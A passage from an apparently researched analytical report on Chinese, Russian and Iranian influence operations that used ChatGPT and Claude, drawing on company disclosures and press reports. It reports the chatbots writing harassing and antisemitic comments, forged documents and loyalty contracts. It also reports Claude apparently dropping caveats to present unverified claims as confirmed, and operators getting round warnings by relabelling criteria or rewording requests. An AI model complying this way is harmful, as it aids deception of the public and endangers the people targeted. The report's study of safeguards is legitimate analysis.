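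The Data Center Bandwagon users also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They posed as immigrants, students, mothers and investors in the United States, and asked ChatGPT to write messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, to talk about the failings of US policy. OpenAI considered this a new tactic because the operators wanted a real person with an existing audience to make the criticism. OpenAI does not report whether the messages had any effect.

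The Tech and Tariffs accounts covered a wider range of subjects and languages. They requested cartoons about tariffs that showed Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping, and text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. The X accounts that posted this material also interacted with a group of accounts spreading a false story that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. OpenAI found none of its models' text in the posts about the supposed leak. It inferred that the two groups probably belonged to one network because they interacted and because accounts in both quoted the same tweet within hours.

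### What ChatGPT refused and what it supplied

The clearest refusal concerned Li Ying, a dissident whom the user in the Takaichi case had also described harassing. The Data Center Bandwagon users asked for short insults aimed at his team's X account, and ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. OpenAI does not report whether the users got insults elsewhere. They also asked for publicly available information about Li, and OpenAI does not mention ChatGPT refusing that request.

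ChatGPT was less strict, or at least less consistent, with the other cluster, Tech and Tariffs. OpenAI writes that its users "generated" large batches of Chinese-language comments and articles, some of which harassed dissidents or spread antisemitic tropes, such as the claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". The word "generated" implies that the model wrote at least part of this material. The only limit OpenAI reports on ChatGPT's help to this cluster is the partial refusal described earlier, which concerned a surveillance system.

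OpenAI does not explain the difference. An insult aimed at a named person is fairly easy to recognise in a single request, and the comments about other dissidents may have been milder or less direct. The model may also have behaved differently on different days. Outsiders cannot tell without the prompts, and OpenAI does not say how many hostile requests each cluster made or how many ChatGPT refused.

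Most of ChatGPT's other work was ordinary, such as captioning pictures of power lines and data centres, removing links from text and formatting data for spreadsheets. The Data Center Bandwagon users also requested code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. Such code could let a few people run many fake accounts, but marketing agencies use similar tools. OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT supplied the code.

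Both clusters also used ChatGPT for work reports, and the Data Center Bandwagon team's reports described what it hoped to do. One report proposed building believable Facebook personas over time, combining ordinary posts with paid advertising, and keeping spare accounts in case Facebook closed some. OpenAI found the team doing nothing this long-term in public. The reports also helped identify the operators, because they indicated that the company probably worked for provincial governments.

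OpenAI does not disclose what first exposed either cluster. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) reported that OpenAI caught the campaign because the operators used ChatGPT to create content. That explains why OpenAI could see the accounts, but not what drew attention to them among hundreds of millions. In the June discussion, OpenAI's investigators named several signs that the data centre accounts were foreign, including prompts in Chinese, activity during Beijing business hours and the work reports. One investigator added that the company had to be careful about revealing exactly how it detects such users.

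A single request for a comment about electricity prices would stand out only for the language of its prompt, and many honest users write in Chinese when they want English text. The work reports and the pattern of working hours came from the accounts' wider activity, so the case against these operators rested largely on account-level evidence, even if something else started the investigation.

### Almost no audience

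Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. Albert Zhang, one of the investigators, joked that a typical tweet about data centres had three views, from himself, Nimmo and probably the operator.

In its published case studies, OpenAI rated only Tech and Tariffs, which it placed in Category One. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, which suggests that Data Center Bandwagon was in Category Two. Nimmo said that its operators had been active on both X and Facebook, and activity on a second platform would be enough for Category Two even if nobody read the posts.

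ChatGPT supplied short political comments for both Fish Food and the Chinese operation. Rybar's comments in Fish Food appeared on accounts that often had tens of thousands of followers. The Chinese accounts for which OpenAI gives details were only months old and had few or no followers, and better English did not bring them readers.

### OpenAI's stake in the debate

OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in how Americans view them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Clearly, people hate data centers*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the public's hostility in August while the company was expanding its Stargate data centre programme. CyberScoop noted in June that OpenAI "is not a neutral party". A report that Chinese operatives stirred up opposition to data centres could help the company by making that opposition look foreign.

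The timing made this worse. Five days before OpenAI published its findings, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups were blaming China for hostile social media posts, while critics accused the groups of using the country as a bogeyman. Republican leaders of a House committee had just asked the White House and the FBI to look into foreign influence on the data center debate. Senator Tom Cotton requested a Justice Department investigation the day the findings came out.

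Gizmodo called the findings "a convenient narrative" for technology companies and warned against using them to dismiss people's real worries about energy. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said politicians would use the findings to blame foreigners whatever OpenAI had concluded. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it had not read the document but opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

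OpenAI replied that it had never blamed China for the opposition. "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). He called views on both sides reasonable and sincerely held. Zhang said Xi Jinping would be welcome to criticise American data centres under his own name, but not through a fake account posing as an American.

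OpenAI reported that hardly anyone saw the posts and that its own product had made them. Neither finding is flattering or especially useful to a lobbyist, which is a good answer to the charge that the company invented or inflated the campaign's effect. But its language was less restrained than its findings. It described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". At the June event the host asked whether Americans were being led to "oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures", which is close to the argument Nimmo had disowned two weeks earlier.

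Independent researchers mostly support the more modest claim. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed opposition to data centres for a year, found that Americans were leading the conversation, and saw no large foreign campaign. The two partial exceptions were a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, whose operators may only have wanted advertising money.

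Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team had not "found much" either. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, which carried the NPR story, also cited a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, a majority too large for tweets with three views to have produced.

Some analysts nevertheless think OpenAI was right to take the campaign seriously. FDD (2026) compared it with Chinese accounts that posed as Texans in 2022 to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants. OpenAI likewise compared the 2022 operation with its own treatment in the false story about leaked data. The comparison makes it more believable that Chinese operators would target an American industry that competes with China's, but it does not show that they had any success.

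The stronger objection is that OpenAI, which finds many operations, may have given a tiny one its own report, with a title about AI debates, because the subject matters to the company. Zhang offered another reason, saying that directives in the Chinese system come from the top, so a theme that appears in one small operation may soon appear in others. Both motives could be at work, and outsiders cannot separate them using what OpenAI has published.

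OpenAI could make its attribution easier to check by naming the technology company. Zhang said he had used one of OpenAI's tools to search Chinese-language sources and compile a report on the company. If those sources are public, other researchers could look for the company's government contracts themselves instead of relying on OpenAI, which wants to build more data centres.

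## Fake institutes and invented journalists run from Russia and Iran

Newspapers printed Manuel Godsin's articles because he appeared to be a scholar. Three operations that OpenAI exposed in August and October 2026 relied on similar false credentials. Two Russian operations posed as research institutes, and an Iranian one offered editors articles by seven invented freelance journalists. All three used ChatGPT, but most of what made the two institutes look real came from other sources.

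### Advertising for the International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute (IBI) calls itself an "expert community" and gives a street address in Israel. Its website carries academic articles, profiles of well-known scholars and the "sovereignty index" mentioned earlier. On 25 August OpenAI announced it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, whose users were promoting the institute.

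The users mainly asked for social media posts advertising articles on the website. Some posts appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others on accounts that looked like ordinary people's but did little except share IBI articles. The users also generated replies to real writers on Substack. The institute's account posted these replies, usually with a request to follow its channel.

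One of the users also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity.

### From the posts to the institute

OpenAI's security teams traced the AI-generated posts to the accounts that produced them, according to Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*. OpenAI does not disclose what made it look at those posts.

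The accounts then led investigators to the rest of the operation. The users could hardly promote the institute through ChatGPT without naming it and so revealing their interest in it. The logo requests pointed to Telegram channels that might otherwise have seemed unrelated, some of which shared IBI's posts.

The remaining work needed no access to ChatGPT. Investigators searched elsewhere for the text of 36 articles that the website had published between September 2025 and May 2026 and linked to its experts. The site had copied 34 of them. One, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American research organisation, but appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Kate Hooper co-wrote the original, so somebody may have mistaken Howell for her.

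Other pages seemed to be machine translations. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition", using a word that means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition because of its parties' colours. OpenAI's models had not written the reports on countries' sovereignty either. The users had taken care to remove signs of Russian from their ChatGPT posts, but the website those posts advertised still contained a Russian word.

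### Independent checks and the institute's denial

Because the website was public, outsiders could check it without OpenAI's data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that Fortune contacted some of the experts named on the site. One did not know that the site was using her name until the magazine called. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose real article the site had posted, said she had no association with the institute. Two other experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed.

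Fortune also looked at archived copies of the website and found nothing published before October 2025. OpenAI's sample includes articles dated September, so the site may have backdated some of them, or the archive may have missed a few weeks.

Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the list, and that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF, which the site named as a partner, denied that it was one.

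After the French newspaper Le Monde reported on OpenAI's findings, the institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. It argued that use of its name or publications by third parties "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding". This is a reasonable point about the ChatGPT accounts, since anyone can advertise someone else's website, but it doesn't explain the copied articles or the dead experts. Brandt noted that the statement also didn't address UNICEF's denial. No person signed the statement, and the website names no founder or leader. The article on migration now carries Hooper's name instead of Howell's, which suggests that someone at the institute read OpenAI's findings.

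These checks show that the institute misrepresented itself, but not who runs it. OpenAI said the ChatGPT users were in Russia but did not name a government body. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

According to Ynetnews, the German news magazine Der Spiegel reported that online evidence links the institute to Dor Moriah, a charity that is run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds and allegedly has ties to Russia's foreign ministry. Neither organisation answered the magazine's questions. There is good evidence of a promotional campaign from Russia, but only weak evidence that the Russian government controls the institute.

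Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. In the No Bell case, the information had gone the other way. According to Brandt, Meta found that the operators had also tried to post fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic research platforms.

The posts drew few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, even though one that posed as an American outlet used garbled English, promising readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

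### Dark Clark and the Social Research Center

OpenAI described the other two operations on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It called the Russian one "Dark Clark", after "Mia Clark", a false identity the operators used. They worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of their activity seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

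According to Bot Mutiny, they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. The status reports in the Takaichi case were similar, but that user had first asked for help with the campaign itself.

The operators' reports described an organization called the Social Research Center. It presented itself publicly as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators appeared to control it through Mia Clark, a name they used to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work.

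The Social Research Center's researchers were real people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center. Much of this was original research by the staff. The center paid people to write its articles, whereas the Burke Institute had taken articles from real scholars without asking.

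Neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny explains why a campaign against Ukraine included research on Indian migrants. The operators may have wanted the center to build a good reputation before it took up more political subjects, or they may have wanted local staff they could later use for other tasks.

### A forged email to schools in Lima

The best-documented episode took place in Peru in May 2026. The operators claimed that they had emailed schools while posing as Lima's regional education directorate and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement many Poles associate with wartime massacres. By the operators' account, some schools complied and sent back photographs.

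Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI confirmed that the stories existed. The operators' claims are the only evidence for much of the rest, including how many schools took part. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Other parts of the campaign used fake leaked documents and audio recordings. ChatGPT's part in these varied:

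| Material | ChatGPT's part | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the superior | Wrote, translated and edited them | Meant for internal use |
| Fake leaked documents | Created them | Some of the documents and recordings circulated online |
| Audio recordings | Wrote scripts for them | As above |
| The email to schools in Lima | Bot Mutiny reports none | Matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press |
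| The Social Research Center's articles | Apparently none in much of the material | More than 60 published |

Antoniuk reported that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. She did not identify those claims, so it is unclear whether any came from the documents and scripts ChatGPT produced. A denial is also an ambiguous sign of success, because it shows that officials thought the claim was worth answering, but the denial may have reached more people than the forgery did.

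OpenAI rated Dark Clark in Category Five, the level at which prominent people amplify an operation's material. The Polish politician's reaction seems to meet that test, though Bot Mutiny does not report which episode earned the rating. If it was this one, the politician may have been responding in good faith to what looked like a real school event.

### The possible link to Politology

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific group, but it saw possible connections to Politology, also called La Compania, a Russian network of political operatives that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's businesses. Prigozhin ran the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that interfered in the 2016 American election. He reportedly died in August 2023, but the network kept working in Africa and Latin America.

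In February 2026 Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, and its partners published an investigation based on leaked internal documents. According to Lautman's summary, its main finding was that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over the network. If Dark Clark belonged to Politology and the documents are genuine, the operation would have a fairly direct connection to the Russian state.

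Two kinds of evidence connect Dark Clark to Politology. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner.

The claims of credit are weak evidence, since these operators are known to have taken credit for other people's work. The questions are also ambiguous, because members of Politology might want to know what outsiders had found out about them, but so might a competitor or a contractor. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both sets of activities.

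In July, a separate investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, the project that tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation, reported that Politology had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. The project had found subscription invoices tied to a man who coordinated the network's activities in the Central African Republic. According to Lautman, the investigation did not establish whether those subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark. Dark Clark's link to Russia is solid, its link to Politology is plausible, and its link to the SVR depends on the link to Politology.

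### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT more for material that the public would read. Its operators wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs. They invented seven writers, including Ervin B. Hoskins, Sophia Gonzalez and Michael Harrison. Most were presented as American, but one, Noah Lamington, supposedly lived in New Zealand.

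*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators prepared an article. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, and the operators decided whether to accept them. They then asked for a covering email to the editor. They also had ChatGPT write Harrison's professional biography. Several of the writers had social media profiles, so an editor who looked them up would have found some confirmation.

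OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, the earliest from July 2025. Publication sped up in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Antoniuk reports roughly a dozen outlets, while the Washington Post reports at least 20, according to Сизов (2026) in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*.

The article count includes republished copies, so the operators wrote fewer than 100 different pieces. One Hoskins article accused Donald Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, of letting his financial interests shape policy on Iran. PeaceVoice, an American service that distributes opinion articles, ran it on 12 June, and two left-wing sites, CounterPunch and LA Progressive, ran it in the following days. *Іран використовує ШІ для дискредитації США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Radio Svoboda article,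 traces this spread and calls the piece one-sided. It also notes that leading American media had repeatedly covered Kushner's possible conflict of interest, so an editor would have had little reason to find the argument unusual.

PeaceVoice also supplied a column by Hoskins to the Port St. Joe Star, a small weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, told the Washington Post that he had thought the column suitable for his readers. He did not check who Hoskins was because PeaceVoice had supplied the paper for years. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The photograph of Hoskins beside the column was also fake, and OpenAI's verification tool identified it as made with the company's tools.

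Some of the outlets had large audiences, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers in August, and some promoted the articles on their own social media accounts. But follower counts do not show how many people read an article. Also, Daily Kos, one of the better-known outlets on the list, had published Hoskins in a section where users post without the editing that staff writers get.

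### Comments that few people noticed

The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in Persian and English, often posted within minutes of one another. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), their message was that the United States was aggressive, Israel was an unreliable ally and Iran was a victim resisting pressure. They sent more than two dozen series of hostile replies in Persian to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain.

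Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reported that most comments got a few likes at best, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators made these results look better in their internal reports by counting the views of other people's posts they had commented under. OpenAI called the figures misleading.

OpenAI rated the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. So the same operators, using the same model, did much better with editors than with comment sections. No Bell's operators had likewise done better with newspapers than on Facebook.

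OpenAI thought the accounts came from Iran and that the activity looked like a commercial company's campaign for hire, but it could not identify the company or a client. The Radio Svoboda article goes beyond these findings by attributing the invented journalists to Iran's intelligence services. The inflated view counts would fit a campaign for hire, because a contractor has a customer to impress, although the state employees in the Takaichi case also had superiors to satisfy.

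Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny and Iran Journal do not mention what first exposed either October operation. One possible lead to the Iranian accounts was already public. Meta had come across the name Michael Harrison in March, when it stopped an Iranian influence campaign, and platform data on some of Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran.

### Why the highest-rated operation needed so little generated text

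OpenAI gave Dark Clark the highest rating it has given, but the operators seem to have produced less public material with ChatGPT than the people behind the data centre comments, which almost nobody saw.

The work that helped Dark Clark most required very little writing. An email telling schools to hold an event might be a few paragraphs long. If it worked, it was because it seemed to come from the education authorities and because somebody then got the story into the press. A language model can improve the wording of such an email, but it cannot make a head teacher trust the sender. The Social Research Center did need a lot of text, and it had paid researchers to write it.

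The Breakout Scale also rates an operation by the furthest point its material reaches. One politician's comment can lift a campaign to Category Five, while ten thousand unread tweets on one platform stay in Category One. So an operation that concentrates on a few good forgeries tends to score higher than one that uses a chatbot to post in bulk.

OpenAI observed that, among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is probably true, but if OpenAI measured reach with the Breakout Scale, it is partly true by definition, because appearing in mainstream media puts an operation in Category Four.

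Older cases support the conclusion better. In 2016 and 2017, Russian military intelligence placed articles in Western outlets under the name of Alice Donovan, an invented journalist. In 2020, people connected with Prigozhin's troll farm ran PeaceData, a sham news site that commissioned articles from real journalists who did not know who ran it. Hoskins closely resembles Donovan, and the Social Research Center resembles PeaceData. OpenAI wrote that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

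Dark Clark's operators may have written their campaign material with another company's chatbot, so we can't conclude that they hardly used AI. The No Bell operation used ChatGPT to write long articles and also reached Category Four, so the other cases don't show that operations do better when they use ChatGPT less.

### What a refusal could have stopped

Bot Mutiny, Antoniuk and Iran Journal mention no refusals in the two October cases, and OpenAI reports none in the Burke Institute case. A stricter model might have affected the operations, though not all in the same way.

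The request that was easiest to recognise as deceptive came from the Burke Institute's promoters, who told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. If ChatGPT had refused, they would have had to post in worse English or find another tool. The institute would have lost some advertisements that few people saw, but its website would not have changed. OpenAI might also have lost the lead it used to start investigating.

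Dark Clark offered a better opportunity for refusal. The wording of a request for a fake leaked document can reveal the deception, much as the plan against Takaichi did, and some of the forged material later circulated. Refusing the request would have forced the operators to forge the document themselves, as people did long before chatbots. Refusing to edit the internal reports would have protected nobody in Peru and, as in the Takaichi case, might have deprived OpenAI of evidence.

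Bogus Bylines is the hardest case for a request-level safeguard, even though ChatGPT probably contributed more to it than to the other operations. Freelance writers often ask for help fitting an article to a magazine's guidelines, and an Iranian who opposes the war may sincerely want to make that case in English. The deception became visible only when the same Persian-speaking users turned out to be writing as several American authors. Detecting that would require comparing many conversations, or several accounts.

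Editors could have used a simpler test and asked Ervin B. Hoskins for a video call, which would have been difficult to arrange because he was invented. Few small publications do this for an unpaid opinion column, and those that got Hoskins's columns from PeaceVoice had no direct contact with him.

Banning the accounts did not end the series either. OpenAI had closed all of them by August 2026, according to Iran Journal, but the Port St. Joe Star published its Hoskins column in September, and the latest article OpenAI found is from October. Some of these may have been reprints or drafts that editors already had, but if any were written after the bans, the operators had found another way to write them.

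## Russian state media and Iranian propaganda offices using Claude

OpenAI could not establish who employed the people behind Dark Clark or Bogus Bylines. In three cases from its September 2026 report, however, Anthropic linked one Claude user to Politology (the network that may also be behind Dark Clark), four to Russian state media, and three to Iranian state propaganda institutions. Most of these users seem to have belonged to organisations that already had staff, routines and ways of reaching an audience.

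### Refusals, partial refusals and warnings

Claude objected to some of this work, but its objections did not always limit what the user got. In a full refusal, a model does none of what the user asked. In a partial refusal, it does only part of the task, as when ChatGPT explained how to store data on "key persons" but not how to collect it. With a warning, the model completes the task but says what is wrong with it.

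An operator who gets a full refusal has to change the request, do the work by hand or go to another model. If the refusal is partial, the operator has to do this only for the missing part. If the model complies but adds a warning, the operator has the finished text and can delete the warning. A warning might make an honest user reconsider, and investigators may later find the exchange useful, but it hardly hinders someone who already knows that the work is deceptive.

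Across the three cases, Anthropic reports one full refusal, two warnings and no partial refusals. It does not disclose how many requests Claude simply carried out.

### A radio station in Bangui

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used a Claude account to produce scripts, briefings, graphics and posts for the radio station Lengo Songo and its partners. The Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026). The user supplied the topics and talking points, which mostly praised the government and Wagner and attacked France and the domestic opposition. The user also told Claude to avoid formatting habits that would make the text look machine-written. Listeners were supposed to think Central African journalists had produced the material.

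The same account handled much of the station's personnel work. Claude wrote job descriptions, contracts, a dismissal procedure with three strikes, and criteria for scoring articles. The user then had it score the staff's work and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. Anthropic describes Claude's response to only two of the user's requests:

| What the user wanted | Claude's reported response | What the user still obtained |
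|---|---|---|
| Scripts and posts with pro-Russian talking points | No objection reported | The material, for daily use |
| Contracts requiring loyalty to the president and "Russia and its contingent" | No objection reported | The contracts |
| Scores for staff and advice on dismissals | Warning about the political weighting | The scores, with neutral labels |
| Regular updates on opposition politicians | No objection reported | The updates |
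| Forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents | No objection reported | The forgeries, though Claude's part in them is unclear |
| Text naming real people as militants | Full refusal | A different version of the story, based on anonymous sourcing |

After the warning about the scores, the user relabelled the political criteria in neutral terms and kept scoring. Renaming a criterion that makes up a third of an employee's score does not change its weight, so a journalist who wrote the wrong things about France would presumably have lost the same number of points. Claude had recognised the problem in the first version but apparently did not treat the relabelled version as the same request.

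### The request to name militants

The request Claude refused was more dangerous. The user wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

In an earlier case, in May 2024, three masked Wagner men and a gendarme seized Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American NGO, in the south-east of the country. Three days later Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph and called him an American spy. Figueira told All Eyes on Wagner that his captors beat him and kept his wrist handcuffed to his ankle for two days. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to ten years, and the authorities released him on humanitarian grounds the following April. The story did not cause his arrest, since it came afterwards, but the station was working alongside people who could detain and torture those it accused.

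Claude's refusal may therefore have protected somebody, which is hard to claim for ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Takaichi. Anthropic writes that the user then "pivoted to anonymous-source framing instead". If the new version left out the names, the refusal removed the part most likely to get someone arrested, but if it still named people and only attributed the accusation to unnamed sources, they were hardly safer. Anthropic does not disclose which happened, or whether Claude wrote the new version.

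### A tip based on invoices

The investigation began outside Anthropic, prompted by invoices that All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes. They were for basic subscriptions to the two chatbots in April and May 2026, each costing a little over €20 a month. The billing address was a building with tourist apartments on Madrid's Gran Vía. One ChatGPT invoice was in the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui and whom outlets tied to Politology had been smearing.

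These payment details could have belonged to any European customer. All Eyes on Wagner recognised the subscriber because the email addresses on the invoices led to Politology's media manager in the Central African Republic, whose network it had already investigated. All Eyes on Wagner publishes his name. Anthropic does not name its user, but it describes a local media coordinator for Politology in Bangui, who is almost certainly the same man.

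By early July Anthropic had confirmed receiving the information and was investigating. It later removed the account and built automated detections based on the user's behaviour. Anthropic first identified the operation through the tip, not its own monitoring. The account's activity included loyalty contracts, forged government documents and a request to name people as militants, which account-level monitoring would seem able to detect. Perhaps much of this happened after the tip, while investigators were watching. If not, a small group of outside researchers noticed a user whom Anthropic should have been able to find on its own.

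OpenAI's description of the same man's ChatGPT use is much less alarming. A representative told All Eyes on Wagner that a group of accounts linked to the subscriptions had been used mainly to translate and summarise press reviews about the country and to do open-source research. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The operator may have kept the more sensitive work for Claude, or OpenAI may have disclosed less about it.

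### What the operation gained, and its link to Moscow

Claude probably saved the operation labour, but writing was a small part of what such campaigns cost, and a chatbot doesn't remove the need to pay editors. Leaked Politology documents list 39 articles about Figueira in African media for $22,750, according to All Eyes on Wagner. That is about $583 per article, enough for roughly two years of a basic Claude subscription. The fees may have covered some writing as well as publication, but Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine* reports that the network often spent more than $300,000 a month on publishing articles.

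Using Claude might reduce the number of people who know about the operation. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist, worked for Russian agents for two and a half years before he fled the country. Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* reports his account of cash payments, intermediaries and intimidation. A coordinator who writes with Claude may need fewer people like Yalike, any of whom could later talk to reporters. But the coordinator's conversations gave Anthropic much of the same kind of information that Yalike gave reporters.

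Anthropic put the operation in Category Four because the radio station broadcast the operation's content daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster through an arrangement that included exchanging airtime for places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. Anthropic gives no audience figures, so the rating mostly reflects the station's existing reach.

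Anthropic calls this a "Russian state-directed covert operation", a conclusion that depends on two links. The user's link to Politology is well supported, since both Anthropic's inquiry and the invoices support it. Politology's link to the SVR rests largely on the 1,431 leaked pages behind Forbidden Stories' *Russian agents*. All Eyes on Wagner used the same pages, so the two groups are not independent sources for that link. Radio Lengo Songo had dismissed an earlier Forbidden Stories investigation as "false allegations".

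The findings had at least some political effect in the Central African Republic. On 26 September, Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reported that an opposition platform had asked for an investigation into the use of Claude to discredit government opponents.

### Four accounts supplying Russian newsrooms

The second case involved four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media:

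- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition politicians' social media posts into Russian articles. Some appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a state news agency.
- A contractor with links to Russia wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español and a Telegram channel, supervised by a Sputnik presenter and producer. The material also went to a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented Kremlin-aligned views as local commentary.
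- An employee of a state-owned outlet, apparently RT's English-language newsroom, prepared tickers, screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts. The sources included newswires, the defence ministry and the SVR.
- The fourth account apparently served Sputnik Africa. Anthropic says little about it beyond a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

Anthropic had high confidence that the users shared Claude's output with Russian state media. The outlets' connection to the state is undisputed. The Moscow Times (2023) describes Sputnik and RIA Novosti as parts of Rossiya Segodnya, a state media group. Bodnar (2026), in *Filiala de la Chișinău a companiei media care deține Sputnik*, reported that the group still had a branch in Moldova's capital that Moscow financed directly, despite international sanctions. The users' formal positions are less clear, especially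 the former editor's, and Anthropic does not report who paid for that work.

### Why newsroom requests look harmless

Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026) traces how a Romanian poll about Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator overthrown in 1989, reached Sputnik and RIA Novosti. An editor who wants to publish such a poll in Russian might ask a chatbot to translate the article, shorten it, suggest a headline and write a version for Telegram. A foreign correspondent in Bucharest or a researcher studying nostalgia for communism could make the same requests.

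The source of a text also doesn't show whether a request serves an influence operation. RT's employee gave Claude statements from the Russian defence ministry, but Ukrainian analysts also need those statements in English. If Claude refused to translate them, people who want to study Russian propaganda would lose its help, while RT could use a human translator.

Most of the deception took place between and after the requests. The former Sputnik editor's stories went through several Russian and Moldovan outlets, which made them seem independently confirmed. A reader who saw the same report on Sputnik and RIA Novosti might think two news organisations had checked it, although both belong to the same group. A safeguard that checks only a translation request cannot detect how many outlets will publish the translation or who owns them.

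This method did not depend on Claude. *Pro-Kremlin actors exploit USAID scrutiny to destabilize Moldova's pre-election landscape* (DFRLab, 2025) found nearly identical posts across pro-Kremlin channels, some published within the same minute. One story appeared to start on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel, which gave a selective account of a genuine American government document. *Incident Alert 0088* (Tibrigan, 2025) traced a false claim from obscure websites to RIA Novosti, other Russian media, and Telegram channels including Sputnik's. The claim was that Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, would send 700 volunteers to Ukraine after the elections. Neither investigation connects either case to Claude.

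Some of the work was barely covert, which Anthropic's broader definition allows. An RT ticker, for example, appears under RT's own logo, whereas the Telegram channel posed as independent. The users still tried to hide their own identities.

### The warning that claims were unverified

The clearest sign of bad faith came when Claude marked some claims as unverified and the user told it to drop those caveats and present everything as confirmed. This happened in a case that Anthropic ties to Russian state media, presumably this one. Anthropic does not identify the user or the claims, and does not say explicitly that Claude obeyed, though its description suggests that it did.

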